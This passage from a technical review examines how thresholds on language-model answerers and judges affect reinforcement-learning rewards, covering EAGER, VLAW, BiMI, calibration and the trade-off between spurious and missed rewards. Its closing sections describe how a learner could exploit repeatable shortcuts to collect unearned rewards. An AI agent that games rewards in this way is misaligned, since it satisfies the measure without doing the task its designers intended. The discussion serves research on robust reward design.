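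EAGER also reports a less reassuring measurement, the number of attempts the answering model made before it gave the right answer, for a hundred trajectories of the one-room "put next to" task. The count starts at the first output other than "no answer". The last column of the table gives the average for someone who knows nothing and tries each possibility once, assuming six colours and three kinds of object (ball, box and key).

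| Masked word | Attempts by the answering model | Trying each possibility in turn |
|---|---|---|
| First colour | 4.37 | 3.5 |
| First object | 2.55 | 2.0 |
| Second colour | 1.69 | 3.5 |
| Second object | 1.25 | 2.0 |

For the second colour and object, the model clearly used the evidence. For the first pair, it needed more attempts than blind trial and error would. Carta and colleagues conclude that the model performs worse on short trajectories and that this does little harm in practice. One could also infer from the figures, though they do not, that once the model stops declining, its early answers may be little better than guesses. The agent may then collect some bonuses simply because the question comes up again at every step. The check that found no problem does not rule this out, because it concerned guesses at the very start, and the count begins later.

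The table is not enough to settle the matter, because successive answers are not independent. The model may output "green" for three steps in a row and switch to "red" when the agent picks up the red ball. Counting each repetition as an attempt gives four attempts, even though the final answer has full support. A better measurement would compare when the model first gives the right colour with when the agent first touches the ball. BabyAI records both, so the test would be easy to run.

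The way the model learned to decline may explain its trouble with early answers. Every "no answer" example in training paired a complete, successful trajectory with a question from another goal, but for most of an episode the model receives an unfinished trajectory with a question from that trajectory's own goal. For example, an agent carrying a red box across the room might be about to put it next to the blue key, as the instruction requires, or next to the blue ball. Halfway through, the two trajectories can look the same, and training on complete ones does not determine what the model should output.

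Cutting demonstrations short would supply the missing examples, but someone would have to label when each answer becomes available. A trajectory cut after the agent picks up the box may support the answers "red" and "box" but not yet "blue" or "key". Carta and colleagues used only complete trajectories to avoid this human labelling.

### An implicit threshold

The masked word only has to be more probable than every other output, so adding "no answer" to the outputs does not set a minimum probability for an answer. Suppose the masked word is "red", and the model gives it a probability of 0.35, gives "no answer" 0.30, and divides the remaining 0.35 equally among the other five colours. "Red" is the most probable output, and with λ at 2.4 the agent receives a bonus of 0.84. If at another step the model gives "red" 0.48 and "no answer" 0.50, the agent receives nothing, even though "red" is more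 probable than before.

The reward therefore has a threshold, but it changes from step to step with the probabilities of the other outputs. Its general level depends on the training data. If the model's probabilities reflect how often each output was correct in training, doubling the number of "no answer" examples doubles the odds of "no answer" against any given word. In the first case above, the probabilities would become about 0.27 for "red" and 0.46 for "no answer", and the bonus would disappear. The formula for keeping mismatched questions therefore also affects how strict the reward is, but changing the strictness this way requires retraining the answering model.

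The right level also depends on how often answers lack support during use, which changes as the agent learns. Rajpurkar and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since a third of their training questions were unanswerable, compared with half of their test questions. Their models also had a no-answer output, but abstained when its probability exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable output, which they thought might be due to the difference in proportions. In EAGER, "no answer" was about as common in the training data as any other answer, but for an untrained agent it is the correct output most of the time, so taking the most probable output is likely to accept too many answers.

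A designer can keep the no-answer class and also set a minimum probability for accepting an answer. *VLAW* counted a robot's attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. In EAGER, a minimum of 0.5 would have blocked the answer at 0.35 without retraining. It would not replace training on the mismatched pairs, because a model that had never seen them could still assign 99% probability to the colour of the only box in the room.

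### Mismatched instructions in later work

No later system appears to have adopted EAGER's no-answer class itself. *Improve the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning through semantic exploration* (2023) cites EAGER, but its agent queries an outside source of knowledge. Mismatched pairs are more widely used, especially in reward models for robots. The idea may not have come from EAGER, because swapping instructions is an obvious way to produce negative examples.

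*Robometer* (2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress from video and sets the target to zero when the video shows correct behaviour for a different task. In *RynnValue* (2026), 10% of training samples receive an instruction from another trajectory, and the model learns to label the video as mismatched and the task as unsuccessful. The model does not learn to predict the time remaining from these samples, because the original completion time is meaningless under the wrong instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) comes closest to filling the gap in EAGER's training data. It combines wrong and near-miss instructions with successful attempts cut short to show partial progress.

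*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023), a critique of language-based rewards, gives a reason to doubt that better negative examples are enough. It studies agents that earn extra reward when their behaviour matches an instruction. It argues that a model trained by small, continuous adjustments will give some reward to a partial match, such as cutting down something else when the instruction is to cut down the tree. Its analysis predicts that learning slows as these false rewards grow, even if a full match always earns more. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, language rewards helped a basic learning algorithm, but agents with them learned more slowly than agents with a good exploration method and no language rewards. The classifier for these experiments had trained on difficult negative examples.

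Part of this criticism doesn't apply to EAGER. When "no answer" has the highest probability, the bonus is zero, whereas a continuous matching score would still give the agent some reward. Carta and colleagues also compared their agents with RIDE, an exploration method, although RIDE had no demonstrations to learn from. But EAGER rewards partial matches by design, since each masked word has its own bonus. An agent that picks up the red ball and drops it in a corner may still keep two of the four bonuses.

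Huang and colleagues raise a more directly applicable objection, doubting that any uniform threshold can separate reduced scores caused by near-misses from those caused by errors in the model's estimate. The model might give "red" a probability of 0.35 when the agent approached the wrong ball, or when it picked up the right ball after a long detour. Training on examples of both can move the two probabilities apart. Where they still overlap, a stricter threshold will withhold some rewards that the agent has earned.

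## Choosing the score to put a threshold on

A threshold can separate supported answers from unsupported ones only if supported answers tend to score higher. The obvious score is the probability the model assigns to its answer, but a designer can get several others from the same model. A threshold on most of these scores blocks uncertain guesses but lets through answers the model reached confidently by elimination.

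### Seven scores for the same three answers

Take the question "pick up the ___ box", with six possible colours and red as the known answer, in three episodes:

- **Uncertain guess:** the agent has walked past several boxes without touching any.
- **Confident elimination:** the only box in the room is red, and the agent has not moved.
- **Supported answer:** the room has a red, a blue and a green box, and the agent has picked up the red one.

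In the table, *p* is a probability given the question and the full trajectory, *p*₀ given the question alone, and *p*ₛ given the question and the scene at the start. Logarithms are natural, and all the numbers are invented.

| Score | Formula | Uncertain guess | Confident elimination | Supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | *p*(red) | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Margin over the runner-up | *p*(red) − *p*(next colour) | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
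| Margin over "no answer" | *p*(red) − *p*(no answer) | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Probability of "yes" to "Is the missing word red?" | *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)) | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Agreement across ten samples | samples answering "red" / 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain over the question alone | log *p*(red) − log *p*₀(red) | 0.36 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Gain over the starting scene | log *p*(red) − log *p*ₛ(red) | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.10 |

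A cut-off of 0.5 on any of the first five scores rejects the guess but rewards both the supported answer and the one reached by elimination. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because the answer reached by elimination scores at least as high as the supported one, so any cut-off that rejects it rejects the supported answer too. Only the gain over the starting scene puts the supported answer clearly above both of the others.

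### Where the first five scores fail

The probability of the top answer is easy to read when the answer is one word from a fixed list. Longer answers require a way to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Yu and colleagues compare two answers with token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). Multiplying makes the second answer five times as probable as the first, though only one token differs. Averaging gives 0.54 and 0.55. Averages worked far better as a training reward; with products, their model's score on TheoremQA fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

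A threshold on the average token probability can miss a low probability on the token that matters. If the answer is "the red box" and the token probabilities are 0.99, 0.05 and 0.99, the average is 0.68, even though the model gave "red" a very low probability. One-word answers or option letters avoid the problem.

The margin over the runner-up distinguishes a model that splits most of its probability between two colours from one that favours a single colour and spreads the rest thinly. It works badly for free text, where "sofa" and "couch" can split the probability and leave a tiny margin between two right answers. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that took a large margin as a sign that a model had reasoned its way to its answer. Ruling out the other answers is also reasoning, so it produces a large margin too.

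The margin over "no answer" depends on what the answering model learned to decline. The table assumes a model that never learned to decline in rooms with a single box. Training on mismatched pairs, as in EAGER, should lower the 0.91 for elimination, and with enough suitable examples the margin could also separate the last two columns. But a designer can't tell from a high margin whether the training worked or the model never learned to decline in that situation.

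Agreement across samples is mostly a slower way to estimate the same probability. With ten samples, the estimate for an answer whose probability is 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.14. Sampling is still useful when a service does not reveal probabilities, or when the model reasons at length before answering, since it may then give its final word a high probability even though another run would end differently. Sampling fails when every run relies on the same clue, such as the single red box, because the samples will then agree even if the answer is wrong.

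The probability of "yes" depends on the wording of the question. "Did the agent pick up the red box?" would be a better question than the one in the table, because knowing the colour of the box no longer supplies the answer. The main risk is then that the judge will accept failed attempts. The answer word also matters. *TOPReward* (2026), which uses such probabilities to reward robots, chose "True" over "Yes" because it separated successful from failed attempts most clearly in the models tested. For success detection, it also describes a margin, log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No). A margin of log 4, or 1.39, corresponds to a probability of 0.8 for "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options.

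The probability an untrained judge assigns to "yes" can be a weak signal of correctness. *Confidence as a Reward* tested several scores on RewardMATH, where each mathematics problem has one correct solution and nine wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scoring model, the average probability of the final answer's tokens identified the correct solution 27.1% of the time. The probability of "yes" did so 16.6% of the time, and a mark requested from the model did so 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% for chance. The marks were generally too high and often tied because they were whole numbers. The test measures ranking, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold, but it is a reason to prefer the probability of an answer to a general verdict when the question allows both.

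### The gain, and what to subtract

The gain over a blind answer measures how much the evidence raised the probability of the known answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this score to reward an agent for asking a user useful questions, and applies Bayes' theorem to give it a second reading. For a trajectory and a starting scene, the gain equals

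log [ *p*(trajectory given red and the scene) / *p*(trajectory given the scene) ].

It therefore compares how likely the behaviour is under the goal "red" with its average likelihood across all the goals the scene allows. Picking up the red box out of three is about three times as likely under "red" as on average, which gives the 1.10 in the table (log 3). Standing still is about equally likely under every goal, so it earns nothing.

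This reading assumes that the model updates its probabilities consistently, which language models do only roughly. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that evidence should reduce a consistent reasoner's uncertainty on average, but that a misleading document can leave a real agent more uncertain. A reward can count such a negative gain as an abstention.

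The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is only the question, elimination gains 1.72 and the supported answer gains 1.69, because the view of the room counts as evidence. As in blind filtering, an agent's baseline must therefore include the starting scene.

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a related problem, training a model to write questions that a search agent can answer only by combining several passages. In a sample of 100 questions from an earlier system, Dr. Zero, 17 were answerable without any passage and 81 from the starting passage alone. At least 64 of those 81 would therefore have passed a check that tested only whether a question could be answered without a passage.

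Their reward is the gain over the strongest of several baselines:

*g* = ℓ(all passages) − max ℓ(*b*),

where ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens and *b* ranges over no passage, the starting passage, the result of a single search, and each passage alone. Only 5 of 100 questions written under this reward were answerable with no passage, and 3 from the starting passage. Qian and colleagues also removed one kind of baseline at a time and trained search agents on the resulting questions. Without the starting passage, the agents' average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 37.5% to 31.6%, the largest drop of the four. Without the no-passage baseline it fell to 33.0%. These experiments reward a question writer, so they support the same choice for agents only by analogy, but the starting passage and the starting scene play much the same part.

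If an agent sees only part of the room, the baseline needs to include more than the agent's first view. Suppose the agent turns round and sees that the only box is red. The answer "red" becomes much more probable, so the gain over the first view is large even though the agent has not touched anything. In a simulator, the designer can include the full layout of the room in the baseline. If the baseline also shows a motionless agent for as many steps as the real episode, the length of the recording does not affect the comparison.

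A strict baseline also causes missed rewards. If the only box is red, *p*ₛ(red) might be 0.92, so the gain can never exceed log(1/0.92), or about 0.08, and an agent that picks up the box earns nothing. A rule that requires the probability to double can't reward any question whose baseline is above 0.5. Such questions need to be replaced with ones like "Did the agent pick up the red box?", which works in this room because the probability of "yes" is low at the start and should rise when the agent picks it up.

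The gain can also be large when the answer is still improbable. Evidence that raises the probability of "red" from 0.01 to 0.10 gives a gain of 2.30, more than twice that of the supported answer in the table. Yu and colleagues subtract the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.09 for this answer and 0.60 for the supported one. Another solution is to keep the logarithms but also require a minimum probability, so that an answer must be likely as well as supported by the evidence.

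### VLAW: counting "yes" only above 0.8

*VLAW*, from February 2026, shows the effect of a threshold on a video judge in robotics. Guo and colleagues generate videos of a robot arm attempting tasks such as stacking blocks or scooping peanuts. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, judges from 16 frames whether each attempt succeeded, and the robot's controller then trains on the accepted attempts. Even after fine-tuning on real attempts, the judge's direct answers accepted too many failures, so Guo and colleagues accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. The table adds this rule to the earlier results for the 40 hand-labelled attempts.

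| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule reduced accepted failures from 8 to 2 and raised precision from 65% to 83%, but it also rejected 12 of the 22 successes, up from 7.

That was probably a good tradeoff for *VLAW*. Generating a video takes few resources compared with running a robot, and Guo and colleagues made 500 videos for each type of task, so they could discard some successes without much harm. Accepting a failure is worse than discarding a success, because the controller learns to imitate the failure. Discarding successes would do more harm to an agent that rarely succeeds and learns only from the reward.

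Forty attempts are too few to establish how much the threshold helped. The 95% interval around 83% runs from about 55% to 95% and overlaps widely with the interval for the direct answers. Assuming that every attempt above 0.8 was also a direct "yes", the threshold kept 12 of 23 accepted attempts. Choosing 12 of those 23 at random would leave two or fewer failures about 7% of the time. The improvement is plausible, since a higher cut-off should remove doubtful cases first, but the labels alone don't prove it. They also don't show that 0.8 is better than 0.7 or 0.9, because Guo and colleagues compared it only with the direct answer.

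The robot's average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over two rounds of training, compared with 75.2% for training on successful real attempts alone. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the training with the direct yes/no rule, so it is unclear how much of this gain depended on the threshold.

### What a probability of 0.8 is worth

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 succeed, and likewise for every other score. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, accepting only attempts that score above 0.8 gives a precision of at least 80%, and usually more, because many accepted attempts score well above the cut-off. If the judge is overconfident, precision can fall below 80%. For example, if only 60% of the attempts it scores above 0.8 succeed, precision is 60%.

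According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), language-model judges systematically express more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The paper proposes estimating their uncertainty with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined overconfidence in 14 models, using five measures of calibration. The most common of these, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

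A judge that is well calibrated in one setting can be badly calibrated in another. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model to judge robot videos and corrected its probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. The calibration error was 0.032 on 268 new attempts by a type of robot that the model had trained on, but 0.148 on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data. In the second group, the judge was often underconfident, so a threshold of 0.8 would tend to withhold earned rewards. Chen recommends choosing the threshold with labelled data from the new setting, but has not yet tested the judge as a training reward.

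*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies the same risk for judges of text by testing whether a correction fitted on one task works in another domain. It keeps the judge and the responses fixed, so any failure arises before a learner starts to exploit the judge.

Calibration, like reward precision, depends on how often the learner succeeds. Suppose that half of the attempts in the calibration data succeed, and the judge gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Nine in ten attempts with that score are then real successes. If the learner succeeds only one time in ten, just half of the attempts with that score are.

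Errors can also depend on the length or type of task. *OSReward* (2026) studied judges of agents that operate computers. On the OSWorld benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 for trajectories longer than 16 steps. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, so they could not confirm that an agent had completed the earlier parts of a long task. One cut-off for all lengths would therefore make longer trajectories more likely to earn spurious rewards.

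In some tasks the score barely separates success from failure, so no cut-off can help much. *FailBench* (2026) found that video judges were reliable when they could infer failure from which object had moved, but close to chance when success depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks involving a lot of contact, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. All five specially trained judges that could be compared directly with the general models they came from did worse than those models.

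Temperature scaling of a yes/no score changes the numbers but not their order, so every cut-off on the new scale accepts the same attempts as some cut-off on the old one. Rescaling makes the threshold easier to interpret, but it cannot move answers reached by elimination below answers supported by the evidence. Estimating reward precision requires labels that record whether the evidence supports the answer, as well as whether the answer is right.

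### A hard cut-off or payment in proportion

A designer can make the reward rise with the score, as EAGER does with its bonus, instead of giving a fixed reward above a cut-off. A graded reward keeps information that a cut-off discards. If a clumsy but successful trajectory raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.7, it receives no reward for the improvement under a cut-off of 0.8. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes a similar case for graded rewards in instruction-following, where a response can meet some requirements and miss others.

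A model can still gain by guessing when its reward is proportional to the probability it gives the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that setting the reward equal to that probability gives the same average reward as sampling an answer and giving 1 if it matches, without the noise from sampling. A blind guess among six colours receives 1/6 every time instead of 1 about one time in six.

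If reward is proportional to the probability an output gives the right answer, small rewards for outputs that don't support that answer can add up. Suppose 90 outputs give the right answer a probability of 0.2 without supporting it, and ten support it and give it 0.9. The first group earns 18 units and the second earns 9, so two-thirds of the reward goes to unsupported outputs. With a cut-off at 0.5, only the ten supported outputs earn a reward. But if those ten had scored 0.7 and the cut-off were 0.8, the learner would receive no reward, whereas a proportional reward would still give those ten 7 units.

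GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in reward. Four captions with rewards of 0.17, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.18 receive the same weights as four with rewards of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. A cut-off at 0.5 would set all the rewards in the first group to zero but still leave a difference between the rewards in the second.

Graded rewards may also give credit for near misses. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) scores a model's answer by how probable the reference answer becomes once the model has given its own. For a problem whose answer is 14, an answer of 14 received 0.752 and an answer of 13 received 0.313. Whether this partial credit is useful depends on the task. In arithmetic, a close answer may indicate mostly sound reasoning, but an agent that picks up the wrong box has failed. Evidence from training is mixed even in mathematics.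 When Yu and colleagues added their graded reward to an exact check of the answer, the TheoremQA score rose from 44.8 to 48.8, but the Minerva score fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

The two approaches can be combined, so that one score determines whether to give a reward and another determines its size. For the box question, the rule might require a probability of at least 0.5 and a gain of at least log 2 over the starting scene, and then set the reward equal to the probability. The three episodes in the table would receive 0, 0 and 0.90. *Dr. Free* similarly requires a question to pass checks on its format and on whether the passages contain the answer. The question then receives a reward that rises with the gain and levels off at 3, so that a few very large gains cannot dominate training.

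## Setting the threshold: what spurious and missed rewards cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm a spurious reward does compared with a missed one. A short calculation gives the threshold once both harms are known, but they are hard to determine precisely.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the answering model has given the right answer, and *q* is the probability that the evidence supports it. Paying for a supported answer helps training by an amount *b*, paying for an unsupported one harms it by *c*, and abstaining does neither. The average benefit of paying is

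*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*,

which is positive when

*q* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The threshold is 0.5 if a spurious reward does as much harm as an earned one does good, and 0.8 if it does four times as much harm (*c* = 4*b*). This rule is a form of Chow's reject option, from research on character recognition, in which a machine rejects a character when its best guess is too likely to be wrong.

If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off of 0.8 in *VLAW* would therefore suit a designer who thinks the harm of accepting a failed attempt is four times the benefit of accepting a successful one. The rule also requires the probability that the answer is supported. In the room with a single red box, that probability is zero before the agent moves, however confident the answering model is.

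### Precision and Youden's index can disagree

The table uses invented figures for a learner that produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 support the right answer. Youden's index is the share of supporting outputs that earn a reward minus the share of the other outputs that do. It is 1 for a perfect reward and 0 for one given regardless of support.

| Threshold | Supported outputs paid (of 100) | Unsupported outputs paid (of 900) | Reward precision | Youden's index |
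|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 180 | 35% | 0.75 |
| Middle | 70 | 27 | 72% | 0.67 |
| Strict | 30 | 4.5 | 87% | 0.295 |

Precision improves with each stricter threshold, while Youden's index gets worse. They differ because there are nine unsupported outputs for every supported one. Precision is calculated from the number of outputs, so even a small error rate among the 900 unsupported outputs lowers it a lot. Youden's index is calculated from the error rates within each group, so the sizes of the groups don't affect it.

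The cost rule shows what each criterion assumes. The next table gives the total benefit of each setting, in units of *b*, for three values of *c*.

| Threshold | *c* = *b*/9 | *c* = *b* | *c* = 4*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | −85 | −625 |
| Middle | 67 | 43 | −38 |
| Strict | 29.5 | 25.5 | 12 |

With *c* = *b*/9, the benefits are exactly 100 times Youden's index. In general, maximising the index is the same as applying the cost rule with a threshold equal to the share of supported outputs, which is 0.1 here. Choosing that threshold means treating a spurious reward as one-ninth as harmful as an earned reward is helpful. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to 36 times as much harm per spurious reward.

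Moving from no threshold to the middle one removes 178 rewards, of which only 25 were earned. Moving to the strict threshold removes another 62.5, of which 40 were earned. Although this second move raises precision from 72% to 87%, it is worthwhile only if a spurious reward does at least 1.8 times as much harm as an earned one does good.

### What a reward is worth depends on the training method

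Some methods train the learner to imitate the accepted outputs, as *VLAW* does with its robot controller. If imitation were exact, the learner's next success rate would equal the reward's precision, which is 35%, 72% or 87% in the example. A strict threshold makes sense for these methods as long as missed successes are easy to replace.

In methods such as GRPO, a spurious reward still reinforces the output that received it, but most unsupported outputs in the group get no reward, and training makes them less likely. If the spurious rewards are random, much of their effect cancels over many groups, so *c* may be small. Missed rewards matter more, because a group in which no output earns a reward provides no training signal.

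The cancellation fails if one kind of unsupported output repeatedly earns spurious rewards. The costs *b* and *c* therefore depend on the pattern of errors as well as the training method. Experiments on the question have reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different error patterns.

### Evidence for a strict threshold

The strongest case for a strict threshold comes from research on agents that follow written instructions. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) continues Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn's critique of language-based rewards. It studies models that convert an agent's behaviour and an instruction into lists of numbers and reward the agent when the two lists are similar. The task involves no questions or answers, so the results apply to question-answering rewards only by analogy.

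These similarity scores were often high for behaviour that did not follow the instruction. They stayed high when the researchers played a trajectory backwards, or changed the instruction to say not to do what the trajectory showed. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built an artificial reward from the game's internal state. One version removed the reward from *x*% of the places where the agent should have earned it. Another kept every proper reward but added a small one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering *x*% of the map. Adding rewards lowered the final score more than removing them did. This supports the idea that spurious rewards are worse, but the same *x* probably produced many more spurious rewards than missed ones, because a map has far more locations than instructions have goals.

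In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the reward as an estimate of how well the agent will do from its current state. An underestimate makes the agent overlook a useful state, while an overestimate makes it visit the state more often, and it may then find further overestimates nearby. Using earlier results on this type of reward, they show that the bias has a simple upper bound if the estimate is consistently pessimistic, and that a single overestimate can break this condition. But a reward that is never given is also pessimistic, and it is useless. The argument therefore explains why spurious rewards can be especially harmful, but not how many missed rewards are worth accepting to avoid them.

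Their remedy, BiMI, makes two changes. It first replaces the continuous similarity reward with a single payment of 1, which the agent receives when the score passes a threshold. The agent then moves on to the next instruction, so it can't collect the same reward repeatedly. BiMI also subtracts the frequency with which the score passed the threshold in the previous round of training:

reward = max(payment − frequency, 0).

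The reward is 0.95 for an instruction that seems complete at 5% of steps, and 0.40 for one that seems complete at 60%. Subtracting this frequency from 1 lowers the reward for any instruction that the detector marks complete too readily. It can also lower rewards the agent has earned, because an agent that has learned an instruction well will trigger the detector more often.

Huang and colleagues tested BiMI on Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit objects in order. The scores below combine success rates on the separate instructions and are comparable only within a column. Pixl2R is a similarity reward based on the current video frame, and DEIR rewards exploring unfamiliar situations.

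| Reward added to the game's own | Minigrid | Montezuma | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 0.151 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R, single payment above a threshold | 31.2 | 0.137 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI | 37.5 | 0.162 | 7.95 |
| DEIR | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI, and DEIR | 57.7 | 0.267 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the original similarity reward than with no added reward. In Minigrid, switching to a single reward above a threshold more than doubled the score, raising it above that of the agent with no added reward. In Montezuma, the switch made little difference, perhaps because the agent now received too few rewards. Adding exploration rewards to full BiMI gave by far the best Montezuma score. Strict rewards may therefore work best when something else guides the agent between them.

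BiMI did poorly on Crafter. Every agent with a similarity reward did worse than the agent without one, and subtracting the frequency lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95. Huang and colleagues point out that their fixed instructions took no account of events such as a zombie attack. An agent could do worse by following them faithfully, and a better threshold would not help.

It is also hard to tell how much of the Minigrid gain came from the threshold, because the simpler version of BiMI changed the threshold, made the reward a fixed size and stopped repeated rewards all at once. Any of these changes could explain much of the gain.

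### Setting a threshold from known successes

The designer sets BiMI's threshold by scoring successful examples, in which an expert agent followed the instruction, and choosing a score that most of them pass. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest of 99 scores, for example, a new success has at least a 90% chance of passing, assuming new successes resemble the old ones.

This method is attractive because it needs no examples of failure, but it limits only missed rewards. It guarantees nothing about spurious rewards because the calculation uses no unsupported outputs. If failures score as high as successes, a threshold that passes 90% of successes will also pass 90% of failures.

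Two of the models that Huang and colleagues tested in Crafter show how large the difference can be. With thresholds set in this way, both recognised about 97% of successes. One had a precision of 98% and the other had a precision of 21%. (The combined F1 scores in the same table do not match these figures, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

The limit on missed rewards can also fail during training, because the known successes came from experts and a beginner's clumsier successes may score lower. EAGER's answering model declined to answer too often at first for much the same reason. A designer who needs a limit on spurious rewards also has to score unsupported outputs, preferably from the learner. If 10% of outputs are supported and the threshold accepts 90% of those, it can accept at most 2.5% of the unsupported outputs to achieve a reward precision of 80%.

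High precision on validation data does not guarantee that a reward will help training either. In Crafter, Pixl2R's model had a precision of 98% on validation data, yet agents trained with its original reward scored 9.40, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without it. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to spurious rewards, given for behaviour that was absent from the validation data. That is plausible, but the unhelpful instructions may have contributed as much.

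### Evidence for tolerating guesses

A mathematical model of noisy rewards supports a more lenient threshold. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write programs and receive rewards from an imperfect checker. In their mathematical model, the checker accepts every correct program with the same probability and every wrong program with another. Youden's index, *J*, is the first probability minus the second.

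Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the average weight of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by a margin of

*J*/σ, where σ² = *r*(1 − *r*)

and *r* is the share of all outputs that earn a reward. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output, the share of wrong outputs, *p*, changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

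where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly *J*. If *J* is above zero, wrong outputs decline until none are left. If it is below zero, they take over, and if it is zero, training drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a reward with *J* = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

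This is encouraging for question-answering schemes that occasionally reward lucky guesses. If the answering model recognises every supported answer and guesses among six colours the rest of the time, *J* is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. It stays at 0.83 even when only one output in twenty is supported, which lowers reward precision to 24%. Judged by *J* alone, a threshold that removes every guess is worth having only if it keeps at least five-sixths of the rewards for supported answers.

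*J*/σ is a better measure of speed than *J* alone, because σ also changes with the threshold. In the worked example, *J*/σ is 1.68 with no threshold, 2.26 with the middle threshold and 1.62 with the strict one. The middle threshold gives the highest value even though its *J* is lower than with no threshold, because rewards are rarer and GRPO gives each one more weight.

These figures assume very large groups. With groups of 16 and one output in ten supported for every prompt, the average margin is 1.61 with no threshold, 1.92 with the middle setting and 1.01 with the strict setting. The strict setting falls well behind because 57% of its groups contain no reward, compared with 20% for the middle setting and under 1% with no threshold. Larger groups would reduce this disadvantage but require generating more outputs.

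Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| Youden's index | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
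| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The collapse below zero fits the theory well. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up is less secure, because the experiment stopped before it could. Rad and colleagues also ran the experiment without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to their equations, training with that penalty settles at a mixture of correct and wrong outputs, with more wrong ones when *J* is lower, so noise would then reduce final performance as well.

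In the two runs with *J* = 0.3, rejecting 70% of correct programs did less harm than accepting 70% of wrong ones. The margin *J*/σ explains this finding better than the late-training result that Rad and colleagues connect it to. In that result, errors disappear faster when the checker never rejects a correct program, which predicts the opposite order. At the model's initial success rate, the margin is 1.56 with only missed rewards and 0.68 with only spurious ones. For groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the two values are closer, at 0.75 and 0.60 respectively.

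Other models may be less tolerant of noise. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. The review does not settle whether designers should aim for high precision or a high *J*, since the studies it covers recommend both.

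### Errors that the learner can repeat

The theory of Rad and colleagues assumes that every unsupported output has the same chance of a spurious reward. That assumption would fail if, for example, 20 of the 27 spurious rewards at the middle threshold went to outputs that use one shortcut, in which the agent turns until it can see that the room has only one box, then stops, and the answering model names the colour every time. Youden's index would still be 0.67, but the shortcut would earn a reward 100% of the time and supported outputs only 70% of the time. Training would therefore tend to reinforce the shortcut. If all unsupported outputs came to use it, the index would fall to 0.70 − 1 = −0.30.

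A higher confidence threshold can make this worse, because supported answers may fall below it before answers reached by elimination do. If only 30% of supported answers still passed, the shortcut's advantage would grow from 30 percentage points to 70.
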